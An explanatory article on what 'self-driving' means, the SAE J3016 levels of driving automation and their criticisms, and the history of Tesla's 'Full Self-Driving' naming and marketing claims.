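# What "Self-Driving" Means, and What the Public Expects of Cars That Carry the Name

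## What people mean by "self-driving"

In everyday speech, a self-driving car is one that steers, brakes and accelerates without a person working the controls. The term has no fixed technical meaning. Carmakers, journalists and researchers use it both for cars that a licensed driver must watch at all times and for cars that carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat.

Both kinds were on American roads in late 2026. One is a privately owned Tesla running Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, software that changes lanes, makes turns and stops at traffic lights on ordinary streets. In July 2026 Tesla posted a video of a 93-year-old San Diego woman named Lois who uses it to visit her grandchildren and run errands. Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that Tesla also requires Lois to watch the road the whole way.

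The other car is a robotaxi, a taxi meant to run without a human driver on board. It belongs to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo's service had reached 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). It completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone that month, according to state data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

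### Four questions inside one word

Someone who calls a car self-driving might be answering any of four questions about it. Only one of those questions has the same answer for the Tesla and the Waymo.

| | Tesla with FSD (Supervised) switched on | Waymo robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Who steers and controls speed? | The software, though the driver can override it | The software |
| Who watches the road? | The driver, continuously | The software |
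| Who takes over when something goes wrong? | The driver, at once | The software, which should bring the car to a safe stop; people elsewhere may advise it |
| Who answers in law? | The driver, though a court may find Tesla partly liable too | Not the passenger; normally a company, under rules that differ by state |

Legal responsibility is harder to assign. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) says the person behind the wheel of a Tesla is responsible for it at all times. That includes owners who hardly ever steer. Tesla can also be held liable. In 2025 a Miami jury ordered the company to pay $243 million after finding Autopilot, its more basic system, partly responsible for a fatal crash. A Waymo passenger doesn't drive and so isn't responsible for the driving. Software cannot pay damages or a fine, so a company must be responsible instead.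 Which company is responsible, and for what, depends on where the car is.

Much of the confusion comes from the verb "drive", which can mean working the controls or being the person in charge of the car. Tesla uses it both ways. On its support page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla tells owners that the car can "drive itself almost anywhere under your active supervision" and that they should tap a button marked "Start Self-Driving". The same page warns that the features "do not make the vehicle autonomous". The button and the warning also appear a few lines apart in the 2026 release notes reproduced by Teslascope, a site that tracks Tesla software. Yet a chapter of the same name in the Model S owner's manual contains the sentence "You are driving Model S at all times." The button and the manual can't both be right if "drive" has only one of these meanings.

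### Driver assistance and automated driving

Engineers describe driving automation by listing the work that driving involves and asking whether a person or the car does each part. The usual reference is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers) that is better known as J3016. It defines the **dynamic driving task** as the moment-to-moment work of driving: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other people. Choosing a destination and route is not part of the task.

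A **driver assistance** system does some of the driving while a human does the rest and supervises. An **automated driving system**, or ADS, does all of the driving while it is on. SAE sorts systems into six levels, 0 to 5. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, and Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving.

As SAE uses the term, supervising means monitoring the system, correcting its mistakes and doing whatever part of the driving task it leaves undone. SAE gives the example of a driver who brakes after noticing, in a curve, that the cruise control is no longer keeping its distance from the car ahead.

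Tesla's FSD steers, plans its turns and stops for red lights, but it is still driver assistance. An SAE level describes what the maker designed the system to do and what it left to the human, not how well the system performs, and SAE holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish a system's level. Tesla designed FSD around a driver who catches its errors. It warns in the manual that in rare cases the car may fail to stop for a stop sign or a traffic light, and tells drivers never to depend on the software to determine when it is safe to cross an intersection. A thousand faultless trips would not change that division of labour. Nor would a driver who stopped paying attention, because by SAE's definitions that person still has the role of driver and is neglecting it. A system that is right nearly every time encourages **overtrust**, which means relying on a system for more than it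 can do.

Driver assistance and robotaxis differ in who can use them. Driver assistance needs a capable driver. Brian White, an injury lawyer whom Osmonbekov interviewed, observed that poor eyesight, slow reactions or memory problems make a person a poor backup for the software, yet these are the reasons an older driver might want it. Because a robotaxi doesn't need a capable driver, clients of the Foundation for Blind Children ride in Waymo's cars without a sighted companion, and the foundation's head supports the company.

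SAE uses the term **fallback** for what happens when the system fails or reaches its limits. With driver assistance, the human takes over. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to handle the fallback itself by reaching a "minimal risk condition," a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash, for instance on the shoulder with the hazard lights on. At Level 3, the software watches the road, but a human must take over when alerted. SAE compares that human to someone who can respond to a fire alarm without having watched it. The table separates its second and third questions because a Level 3 user doesn't have to watch the road but must still be ready to take over.

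A system's limits make up its **operational design domain**, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the maker designed it. This domain can be very narrow. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

A car with an empty driver's seat may still get help from people. In **remote assistance**, a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice while the software keeps doing all the driving. Suppose a robotaxi stops for a large object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. If the assistant were steering and braking in real time, that would be remote driving, which SAE does not count as automation.

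### The rival words

"Driverless" is the oldest of the competing terms, and at first it described cars that were not automated. In 1925, Houdina Radio Control sent a car through Manhattan traffic with nobody at the wheel while an operator in a second car steered it by radio. Newspapers called such cars "driverless" even though a person was steering them. SAE objects to the related word "unmanned" because it likewise does not distinguish a car driven by software from one driven remotely by a person. SAE still uses "driverless operation", but only for trips in which an automated system is driving and nobody on board is a driver or on standby to become one.

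"Autonomous" came from robotics and artificial intelligence research, where it described machines that could make their own decisions. The word reached a wider public through the desert and city races for robot vehicles that DARPA, the American military's research agency, held between 2004 and 2007. Google hired veterans of those races for a project it began in 2009, and that project made "self-driving car" a widely known phrase. The project became Waymo in 2016.

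The SAE committee discourages both words. SAE's Nicols told SAE Update (2022) that "autonomous" was unwelcome "right from day one", meaning the first edition of J3016 in 2014. One objection is that the word hides whether a car depends on outside help, such as data sent from other vehicles or the road. Another is that it means self-governing, while these cars do what their users tell them.

Fernández Llorca (2021), in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, thinks the joke misses the point. He argues that the user always chooses the destination and route, and that the levels of automation concern only the handling of the car in traffic, so "autonomous" can simply mean that the car does that part unaided. He is probably right that the word can be defined harmlessly, but he doesn't address SAE's further complaint that people do not share a definition. Some reserve "autonomous"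 for Level 5, others use it for every level, and some American states have written it into law for roughly Level 3 and up.

According to SAE, people use "self-driving" to mean three different things: that no driver is present, that no person is performing the driving task, or that a system is performing any part of that task. Under the third meaning, a car with adaptive cruise control is self-driving.

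SAE prefers the term "automation", and its committee favors "automated driving" over "automated vehicles" because one car can offer several features at different levels, so the level of automation depends on which feature is on. This precision leads to phrases like "Level 4 ADS-operated vehicle", which people are unlikely to use in conversation. Fernández Llorca also notes that "automated" by itself doesn't indicate how much of the driving the machine does.

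Tesla borrowed the name "Autopilot" from aviation for its first driver-assistance package in the mid-2010s. The comparison is defensible, because pilots remain in charge of an aircraft while its autopilot is on. But in everyday English, doing something on autopilot means doing it without paying attention, and drivers using Tesla's system must pay attention.

The Associated Press style guide tells reporters to avoid "semi-autonomous" because "it implies that these systems can drive themselves". Waymo welcomed the change in *New AP Stylebook Guidance Clarifies Language We Use About Self-Driving*. Reporters and editors do not always follow such advice. In early 2022 the *New York Times* ran an opinion article that called a Level 2 system self-driving. Car enthusiasts scorned the article, deservedly according to Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022), an SAE magazine.

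Companies have a commercial stake in these terms. In January 2021 Waymo announced that it would replace "self-driving" with "fully autonomous". It argued in *Why you'll hear us saying fully autonomous driving tech from now on* (2021) that some automakers were using "self-driving" for driver assistance, and that the false impression could lead people to take risks such as letting go of the wheel. Waymo presented the change as a matter of saving lives but offered no data on whether the wording affects what drivers do. The announcement also set its product apart from its competitors'. Waymo has kept the new phrase, and in August 2026 its *From the road* (2026) invited anyone in Dallas to hail "a fully autonomous ride".

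By SAE's standards, the replacement is no improvement. The committee rejects "autonomous", and it also asks people not to call cars "fully automated" if they work only within a particular city centre, since "full" belongs to Level 5. Waymo and Tesla both treat "autonomous" as the stronger claim. Waymo says its cars are autonomous, while Tesla says its cars are not, which leaves "self-driving" as the word for a car whose driver must keep watching. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Tesla had renamed the product "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, where a vehicle design needs **type approval**, an official permission, before it can go on sale. Tesla kept the old name in the United States.

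### Researchers disagree as well

Academic usage is no more consistent. *Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars* (Holstein et al., 2018) reserves "self-driving" for the highest level of automation, meaning cars that can operate without human help and even with nobody aboard. It prefers the term to "autonomous", which it says readers might take to include driver-assistance features such as lane keeping. In 2021, Waymo switched from "self-driving" to "autonomous" to avoid the same confusion. The paper's example of a self-driving car is Waymo's, which works only in certain places and so falls short of the highest level as SAE defines it.

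Dror and Hadar (2024), in *Optimizing traffic signs and lights visibility for the teleoperation of autonomous vehicles*, put the same cars at Level 4 only "in a narrow sense", because they operate in a limited area and sometimes get remote help from humans. They also describe the whole SAE scale as levels of "self-driving car automation", even though its lowest level is an ordinary car driven entirely by a human. In their account of Level 4, a person may take the wheel out of a "personal desire for self-driving", meaning a desire to drive the car oneself, and the same sentence calls the vehicle a self-driving device.

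Fernández Llorca proposes ranking the terms. He treats "self-driving" as a synonym for "automated" that doesn't specify a level, uses "driverless" for Level 4, and reserves "autonomous" for Level 5. Under this ranking, a Waymo is driverless but not autonomous, which contradicts the company's own description. He concedes that all these terms are somewhat imprecise and need context.

His other suggestion, to name the person's role alongside the machine's, looks more promising. At Levels 1 and 2, the human is an assisted driver and fully responsible. At Level 3, the human is the system's backup and shares responsibility with it, which he finds confusing and hopes will be temporary. At Levels 4 and 5, the human is a passenger and has no responsibility. Fernández Llorca did not test these labels on drivers, so we don't know whether drivers would understand them better. But Lois could at least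 learn from them that she has a job to do, which she couldn't learn from "self-driving".

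## The SAE levels of driving automation

Fernández Llorca's idea of naming the person's role alongside the machine's has a precedent in J3016. SAE International gives everyone riding in a car one of three roles. A driver does some or all of the driving. A fallback-ready user is not currently driving but must be able to take over when alerted. A passenger has no part in operating the car. The six levels, numbered 0 to 5, are a way to work out which role a person has while a particular system is on.

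J3016 is a voluntary standard, free to download, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal agency for car safety, recognises its levels and uses them in proposed rules and guidance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025). The standard was written for engineers. In SAE International's interview *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, said it is "not really aimed at the general public". The level numbers make little sense without the standard's definitions, and she said that to follow how those fit together "you sort of have to be a geek".

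### The terms behind the numbers

SAE used a scheme from a 1985 paper by J. A. Michon to separate the dynamic driving task from the rest of driving. The task includes tactical effort, such as choosing a speed or deciding to overtake, and operational effort, the split-second corrections to steering and braking that drivers make almost without thinking. It excludes strategic effort, such as planning the route, so a satnav doesn't automate any part of the dynamic driving task.

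SAE groups two parts of the dynamic driving task under one name, **object and event detection and response** (OEDR), because they matter so much to the levels. The first is watching the road, which means detecting, recognising and classifying whatever is on or near it and preparing to respond, and the second is responding. Every system that steers or brakes in traffic does a little OEDR, since it has to detect the lane lines or the car ahead. SAE calls this "limited" OEDR because there are events the system cannot recognise or respond to. A human must cover those events without knowing in advance which they will be.

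To count as driving automation, a system must also perform its part of the driving on a "sustained" basis. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, so it doesn't count. Neither does conventional cruise control, which holds a fixed speed regardless of traffic.

A human who performs the fallback may continue driving, whereas an automated system performs it by bringing the car to a minimal risk condition. Depending on the failure, the system might stop the car in its current lane, at the roadside, or back at the depot.

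SAE distinguishes a minimal risk condition from a "failure mitigation strategy", a last-resort stop in the car's path. A car might make this last-resort stop because the person who should have taken over has not responded, or because a catastrophic fault has disabled the automated system. The two stops could look identical to someone in the car behind, but only the minimal risk condition counts towards a higher level.

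A feature works as designed only when every condition in its operational design domain holds. SAE says that an accurate description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 must give both its level and its domain.

### From five questions to six levels

SAE sorts features by five facts about them, which work as a sequence of yes-or-no questions. The first "no" settles the level.

1. Does the feature steer or control speed on a sustained basis? If not, it is Level 0.
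2. Does it do both at the same time? If not, it is Level 1.
3. Does it also do all of the OEDR, so that no human has to watch the road? If not, it is Level 2.
4. Can it also perform the fallback whenever the need arises? If not, it is Level 3.
5. Can it do all this on any road, and in any conditions, that a typically skilled driver could manage? If not, it is Level 4. If so, it is Level 5.

| Level | SAE's name | Person in the driver's seat | Example |
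|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Driver | An ordinary car with automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Driver | Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap from the car ahead |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Driver | Steering and speed control together on a highway |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Fallback-ready user | A system that does all the driving in freeway traffic jams |
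| 4 | High Driving Automation | Passenger | Valet parking in a designated garage |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Passenger | A car that can make any trip a human driver could |

"Driver Assistance" is SAE's name for Level 1 alone, although most people also use the phrase for Level 2. Since 2021, SAE has called Levels 1 and 2 together "driver support". Wendling told SAE International that the committee's choice of that term over "driver assist" "just came out that way."

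The committee meant the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 to be "a very bright line", in Wendling's words, because the person may stop watching the road at Level 3 but not at Level 2. Her example of a system below the line was General Motors' Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. It does not guarantee a warning every time something goes wrong, so a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. Some suppliers had begun to advertise such systems as "Level 2-Plus", but Wendling said that "there are no in-betweens". She argued that a maker can't say its system does the whole driving task except when it makes mistakes, because a system that needs someone to catch its mistakes is not doing the whole task.

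Level 4 differs from Level 3 in that the system can *always* perform the fallback. A car that can pull onto the shoulder after a fault, but would need a human if the fault happened on a bridge with no shoulder, is Level 3. A Level 3 system must keep driving for at least several seconds after it alerts the person, and Wendling held that it must handle every time-critical danger itself, because it makes no sense to hand an emergency over to a person. SAE also expects a fallback-ready user to notice an obvious failure, such as a burst tyre pulling the car to one side, and to act without an alert. It does not expect the user to notice less obvious failures, such as glass missing from a side mirror.

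Level 5, called "full driving automation," still allows some limits. A Level 5 car may pull over and wait during a flood or white-out that a human driver couldn't drive through either. It may also be restricted to the United States, as long as the reason is legal or commercial rather than technical.

### What a level describes

The SAE levels classify individual features, not whole cars. SAE gives the example of one vehicle with adaptive cruise control at Level 1, highway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4. With all of these features switched off, the same vehicle is at Level 0. People who speak of "a Level 3 car" usually mean a car with one Level 3 feature, whose owner still does the driving for most of a typical trip.

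The level also depends on the maker's design intent rather than on test results, as with Tesla's FSD. The design and the maker's instructions to users together determine the roles of the user and the system, so the owner's manual is part of the evidence. A Level 5 system therefore remains Level 5 even when it meets a road it can't handle. A person who falls asleep while a Level 3 system is driving is still the fallback-ready user. A prototype taxi that its maker intends to be Level 4 is Level 4 even if a test driver sits behind the wheel, ready to take over.

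A higher number does not mean a safer or more capable system. SAE describes the levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are labels, not ranks. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, but on enclosed courses with barriers to keep everything else out. A Level 3 system that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build. The definition of Level 4 also sets no limit on how often a car may stop and wait. SAE warns against calling a feature unsafe because it falls short of Level 4. It also rejects fractions such as "Level 2.5", which would make it less clear who does what.

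### Four systems classified

**Adaptive cruise control with lane centering.** Adaptive cruise control manages the gap to the car ahead, and lane centering steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Used alone, each is Level 1. Used together, they are Level 2 because they control steering and speed at once. They are no higher than Level 2 because the maker did not design them to handle everything on the road. If a load falls off a truck, for example, the driver has to deal with it. If the driver turns lane centering off, the system drops back to Level 1.

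**A supervised city-street system.** Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reported that Mercedes-Benz would begin offering MB.Drive Assist Pro in selected California cities in December 2026. The system is "point-to-point", meaning it is built to help with a whole trip, not just the highway part. It steers and controls speed, so it too is at least Level 2. Because Mercedes is launching it as driver assistance, with a driver who supervises, it is no higher than Level 2. That is the same level as lane centering with cruise control, though it attempts far more, and a passenger watching it work might well conclude that it also does all of the OEDR. Walford's report appeared in a news column with both "autonomous" and "self-driving" in its title.

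SAE's example of a Level 3 traffic-jam feature works only in dense traffic on freeways without junctions or crossings. It steers, controls speed and does all of the OEDR, so the person may stop watching the road. Then the car reaches a crash where emergency workers are sending traffic down an exit ramp. The feature can't handle this, so it alerts the person, who takes over driving. The feature is Level 3 because it relies on a human for some fallbacks. If the person ignored the alert, the car might stop in its lane with the hazard lights flashing, but that would be failure mitigation, which doesn't raise the level. If the maker redesigned the feature so that it could always reach a minimal risk condition by itself, it would become Level 4, even if it still worked only in traffic jams.

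**A geofenced robotaxi** is one whose software keeps it within a mapped area. The car steers, controls its speed and does all of the OEDR. When a component fails, it switches on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for help. It is at least Level 4 because it performs its own fallback, but it isn't Level 5 because it can't leave its area.

Outside help can change that result. Wendling described to SAE International a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle that it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. If someone in the operations centre sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre, the car is Level 4. If that person steers it past with a joystick, it is Level 3, though a passenger in the back seat could not tell which had happened.

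Product names are no guide to a system's SAE level. In 2017 Mercedes used the name "Drive Pilot" for a Level 2 system. It later gave the same name to a system on its EQS sedan, which The Autopian, a car website, described as Level 3 when Mercedes was preparing to bring it to the United States. Drivers had to watch the road at all times with the earlier system but could look away while the later one was on. Someone who learned to use "Drive Pilot" in the newer car and then borrowed the older one could wrongly believe it was safe to look away.

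"Self-driving" is also ambiguous. SAE found three meanings in use. If the word means that a system does any part of the driving, all four examples qualify. If it means that no person is performing the driving task, only the traffic-jam system and the robotaxi qualify. If it means that no driver is present, only the robotaxi does. SAE attributes the ambiguity to "unstated assumptions about the meaning of driving and driver". It lists "self-driving" among its "deprecated terms", which it avoids because they are imprecise or because people often apply them to Levels 1 and 2. The committee also avoided the verb "drive" and wrote "operate" instead.

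SAE's entry on "autonomous" is longer. SAE objects that the word hides outside help and implies self-government, and it uses "cooperative" instead for a system that depends on communication with outsiders for important functions. A robotaxi that regularly needed advice from an operations centre might count as cooperative, but SAE doesn't say how much help it would take.

### Origins and editions

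Two sets of levels came out in 2013, the year before SAE's. An expert group studying the legal consequences of automation at Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, known as BASt, produced one, with levels from "driver only" to "full automation". NHTSA published the other, with levels from 0 to 4. Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe, social researchers who interviewed developers of the technology, write in *Technology and Society* that NHTSA concentrated on the human's part in "safety-critical control functions", while BASt's top level had the system detect its own limits and return the car to a minimal risk condition. BASt had no higher level for a system without limits.

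SAE's task force talked to BASt and largely adopted the German levels when it issued J3016 in January 2014. Its main addition was Level 5, which separated cars that can drive themselves everywhere from those that can do so only in some places. NHTSA had put both in its top level. The US Department of Transportation later used SAE's six levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, according to Truckinginfo's *SAE International Clarifies Levels of Driving Automation in New Chart*.

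SAE has kept the six levels through every revision, but by June 2018 the document was three times its original length. The first edition used the term "driving modes", which SAE later replaced with "operational design domain" because the older term left out many of the conditions that matter. In September 2016 SAE clarified that each feature has exactly one level, though a system may offer several features. In June 2018 it added that the levels are labels, not ranks, and gave "frequently misunderstood concepts" as a reason for revising.

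SAE produced the April 2021 edition with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The two bodies reduced the American jargon, clarified the difference between Levels 3 and 4, and defined remote assistance and remote driving. They also allowed for a Level 3 car with nobody on board, whose fallback-ready user is elsewhere. In April 2025 SAE issued a separate document, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Truck and Bus Automated Vehicle Systems*, which also assigns levels to features.

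SAE International and ISO are drafting a successor to the 2021 edition. They opened the project on 8 August 2023, and the "CD" in its planned number, ISO/SAE CD TS 22736, marks it as a committee draft. The British Standards Institution's catalogue lists the 2021 edition as "Current, Under Review".

### Criticisms and replies

SAE's defenders do not claim that the levels are the only way to divide up driving. Wendling called J3016 "a convention" that "could be other than it is", and told SAE International that its critics could not even have these arguments without its vocabulary. For the standard's tenth anniversary, SAE published a fuller defence by Eley, King and colleagues (2024), *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*. They describe a document that first gave engineers common terms for technical problems, then covered the roles of humans, and later added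 fleets and remote assistance centres. The standard's editions support this account. But a standard that helps engineers learn can still mislead other people, and most of the complaints are about its effect on them.

#### The numbers look like a ladder

Stayton and Stilgoe argue that numbered levels encourage people to think that automation advances step by step, that it simply replaces human work, and that more of it is better. They report that people in the field commonly treated Level 3 as a stage on the way to Level 4, and described it as a surprise that Level 3 might be harder to engineer. Level 5 became the obvious goal, although John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, doubted in 2018 that anyone would ever reach it. A single level can also cover very different systems. Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and the slow shuttles on their own track at Heathrow Airport were both "Level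 Four".

SAE replies that the levels are labels, not ranks. Stayton and Stilgoe answer, more convincingly, that people don't read numbers that way. The levels do rank one thing, which is how much of the driving the maker has given to the system. The five questions are cumulative, the names climb from "partial" through "conditional" and "high" to "full", and SAE's own account of what it added to the German scheme includes "a step-wise progression through the levels". Readers go wrong when they take the levels as a ranking of quality. Stayton and Stilgoe's work doesn't show how many ordinary drivers make that mistake, because they drew on interviews and public statements and did not test what drivers infer from a number.

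Carmakers have complained about a more basic confusion. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2022), whose members build nearly 99 percent of the cars and light trucks sold in the United States, reported "persistent confusion among consumers and policymakers" in a letter to the J3016 committee. The confusion was about the difference between Level 2 and Levels 3 to 5, especially about what the person in the driver's seat must do. The alliance asked SAE for clearer materials or changes to the standard. Its letter doesn't mention the names alliance members give their products.

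SAE had already tried to help the public with a simplified chart. Wendling told SAE International that the chart's designers never found a correct way to draw object and event detection and response (OEDR). That is unfortunate, because drivers most need to know who is watching the road. J3016's guiding principles include being useful to "law, media, and public discourse", so the fact that it is for engineers does not fully excuse this problem.

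#### Level 3 depends on a person who may not respond

A Level 3 system lets people turn their attention to something else but requires them to take over within seconds of an alert. The Autopian called the level "even more confusing and deeply flawed than Level 2". In *A Critique of the SAE Conditional Driving Automation Definition*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2018) made a mathematical case against the definition in the 2016 edition. They asked what should happen if the system issues its alert and nobody takes the wheel.

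Let *p* be the probability that the person takes over in time. Let *a* be the benefit when that happens, *b* the benefit when the car handles the situation itself, and *c* the cost of a moving car that nobody is controlling. If the system alerts the person, waits a fixed time and then switches off regardless, the expected value is

*ap* − *c*(1 − *p*).

If the system stays on until it has confirmed that the person is driving, and otherwise tries to bring the car to a safe stop, the expected value is

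*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*).

The difference is (*b* + *c*)(1 − *p*), so staying on is better whenever there is any chance that the person will not respond. A design that lets the person refuse the request, in which case the car stops itself, falls between the two. The worst of the designs compared switches off almost at once.

Inagaki and Sheridan concluded that the best design did not fit properly into any of the 2016 levels. It does more than Level 3 required, but the person is still expected to respond, which is not the case at Level 4. They proposed either restoring a level from the 2014 edition, in which the system requests help and stops the car safely if none comes, or rewriting Level 3 to allow this.

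The algebra assumes that people would respond just as often if they knew the car would rescue them, and it leaves out the cost of building a car that can. But the flaw it exposes is real, and the 2021 edition fixes only part of it. SAE's Level 4 examples now include a freeway feature that alerts the person near the end of its domain and parks safely if the person is asleep. A Level 3 feature may do the same where circumstances allow, but it doesn't have to. SAE still describes a Level 3 system as one that disengages "an appropriate time" after its alert, and says only that the car "may" have a strategy for stopping if nobody has taken over.

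#### The maker chooses the level

The level follows design intent, so no outside body measures it. Stayton and Stilgoe objected to companies that described prototypes as "Level Four" while a safety driver remained responsible for them. They argued that such a car could in practice be no higher than Level 3. SAE disagrees, and its 2021 text calls it incorrect to downgrade a Level 4 design because a test driver supervises it. SAE's rule makes sense for an engineer who wants to know what the company is building, but a cyclist next to the car would rather know who is watching the road today, which the level doesn't indicate.

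If the levels were based on measured performance instead, a system that made a serious mistake once in several thousand trips could get a high level, because it would do well in most tests. Its driver might then look away. A level assigned by design intent is at least based on whether the maker has planned for the driver's absence.

J3016 does not check whether a maker states a system's level honestly, but Wendling expected the market and the courts to do so. A company that sold a Level 2 system as Level 3 would face "serious liability", she told SAE International, and its competitors would probably expose it. This is a plausible check on companies that claim too high a level, but it does little about a company that claims a low level and advertises a high one. The driver of a Level 2 system remains in charge and must keep watching the road, but J3016 does not govern product names, so the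 company can choose one that suggests otherwise. Tesla has told regulators that its city-street software is Level 2, and has sold it to the public as "Full Self-Driving".

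## Tesla's Full Self-Driving: the product and its name since 2016

Tesla has sold a product called "Full Self-Driving" in North America since 2016, when buyers got a set of cameras and a promise of software. In late 2026, subscribers get software that can drive a car across a city from one parking space to another. The driver's job has changed much less, because Tesla has never let the owner of a private car stop supervising it.

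| Date | What Tesla offered | What it could do | What the driver had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | "Full Self-Driving Capability" | Nothing yet under that name; the hardware was in the car and the software was to follow | Drive |
| October 2020 | "Full Self-Driving" beta, for a small test group | Steer and control speed on city streets | Keep hands on the wheel and be ready to take over |
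| By May 2024 | "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", previously "(Beta)" | Change lanes, turn at junctions and follow a route | Watch the road, with a cabin camera checking |
| February 2026 | The same name, by subscription only, at $99 a month | Make whole trips on most roads, including parking | Watch the road and be ready to act at once |
| November 2026 | Version 15, for early-access users | The same, with better detection of hazards, according to Tesla | The same |

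### Two readings of "capability"

On 19 October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars would have "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability", at a level of safety well above a human driver's. The hardware included eight cameras, twelve ultrasonic sensors and a forward-facing radar. *All Tesla cars in production to now have full self-driving hardware* (Burgess, 2016) reported that the software would not arrive until 2017. On a call with reporters, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that validating the software and getting regulators' approval would take some time, according to *All Tesla vehicles being produced now have full self-driving hardware* (Ferris, 2016). He also set a goal of a fully autonomous demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which Tesla missed.

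"Capability" can mean what something is able to do now or what it will be able to do once a missing piece arrives, as with a 5G-capable phone sold in a town with no 5G. Tesla's lawyers rely on the second meaning. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024), they argued at a hearing in June 2024 that the company had only said its cars would be capable of driving themselves in the future, after software updates.

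The announcement gives them some support, since its key sentence is about hardware, and some people at the time read it as a claim about hardware. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet* (2016) looked forward to giving the car full control "when that time comes". Others thought it described cars that already existed. Fehrenbacher's Fortune article (2016) was headlined *Tesla Says All New Cars Now Have Full Self-Driving Tech*. Automotive Fleet's *Tesla Production Adds Self-Driving Hardware* (2016), written for professional car buyers, called them "autonomous cars" that "are capable of driving" more safely than a human. WGBH (2016) printed both readings within two paragraphs, first relaying a tweet in which Musk said the new Tesla drives itself with no human input, then explaining that the hardware would "eventually" make full autonomy possible.

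A buyer who read the announcement closely would probably have concluded that self-driving was still to come, but one who saw the headlines or the tweet had good reason to think it already existed. The safety comparison with human drivers also suggests that it existed, because people don't usually make such comparisons about something that doesn't exist yet.

Even on the lawyers' reading, Tesla was predicting that the hardware in those cars would be enough. Ten years later, that looks doubtful. Tesla has moved on to newer computers, and in 2026 it gave cars with the older Hardware 3 a reduced version of the software called "V14 Lite". Lambert reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026) that Tesla skipped a question about upgrades for those cars on its October 2026 earnings call, although it was one of the top five shareholder questions.

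### "The car is driving itself"

Tesla promoted the technology in 2016 with a video. Fortune (2023) describes nearly four minutes of a Tesla driving on side streets, on a highway and through a parking lot while the man in the driver's seat never takes the wheel. In the caption, Tesla said he was "only there for legal reasons" and added, "The car is driving itself." Musk tweeted that "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all)".

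In a July 2022 deposition, Ashok Elluswamy, then Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described how the company made the 2016 video. He was testifying in a lawsuit over a 2018 crash that killed a former Apple engineer. He said the car was not driving itself with technology Tesla had deployed, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023). The video shows the car stopping at a red light and starting again on green, which Tesla's system could not do at the time. *Tesla engineer testifies that 2016 video promoting self-driving was faked* reports that the car followed a predetermined route using 3D mapping. The video was still on Tesla's website when the testimony became public in January 2023.

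Elluswamy said Tesla had not intended "to accurately portray what was available for customers in 2016" but to portray what was possible, according to Newser's *Engineer Says Tesla Self-Driving Video Was Staged* (2023). This explanation again takes "capability" to refer to the future, and it fits the video less well than the announcement because the video's caption is in the present tense and attributes the driving to the car, not its hardware. A Florida judge, Reid Scott, made a similar point in November 2023 when he found nothing in the video to indicate that it was "aspirational", as Dnistran reported in *Judge Finds Reasonable Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew Autopilot Was Defective* (2023). Scott was deciding whether a lawsuit over another fatal crash could go to trial with a claim for punitive damages, so he was describing what a jury could reasonably conclude, not making a final finding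 against Tesla.

### Musk's forecasts and "engineering reality"

In October 2020 Tesla gave some owners in its early-access programme a beta version of Full Self-Driving that worked on city streets. By 9 March 2021 the software was in only 824 vehicles, and Tesla employees had 753 of them. Hawkins's *Tesla privately admits Elon Musk has been exaggerating about ‘full self-driving’* reports these figures from a memo by California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

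That winter Tesla gave the public and the regulator quite different accounts of the software. In December 2020 one of its lawyers, Eric Williams, wrote to the DMV that neither Autopilot nor "FSD Capability" was an autonomous system or had any feature that made the cars autonomous. In January 2021 Musk told investors he was "highly confident the car will be able to drive itself" more reliably than a human that year. In March the DMV held a conference call with Tesla staff, including CJ Moore, then director of Autopilot software. The DMV wrote in its memo of the call that "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ" and that Tesla was at Level 2.

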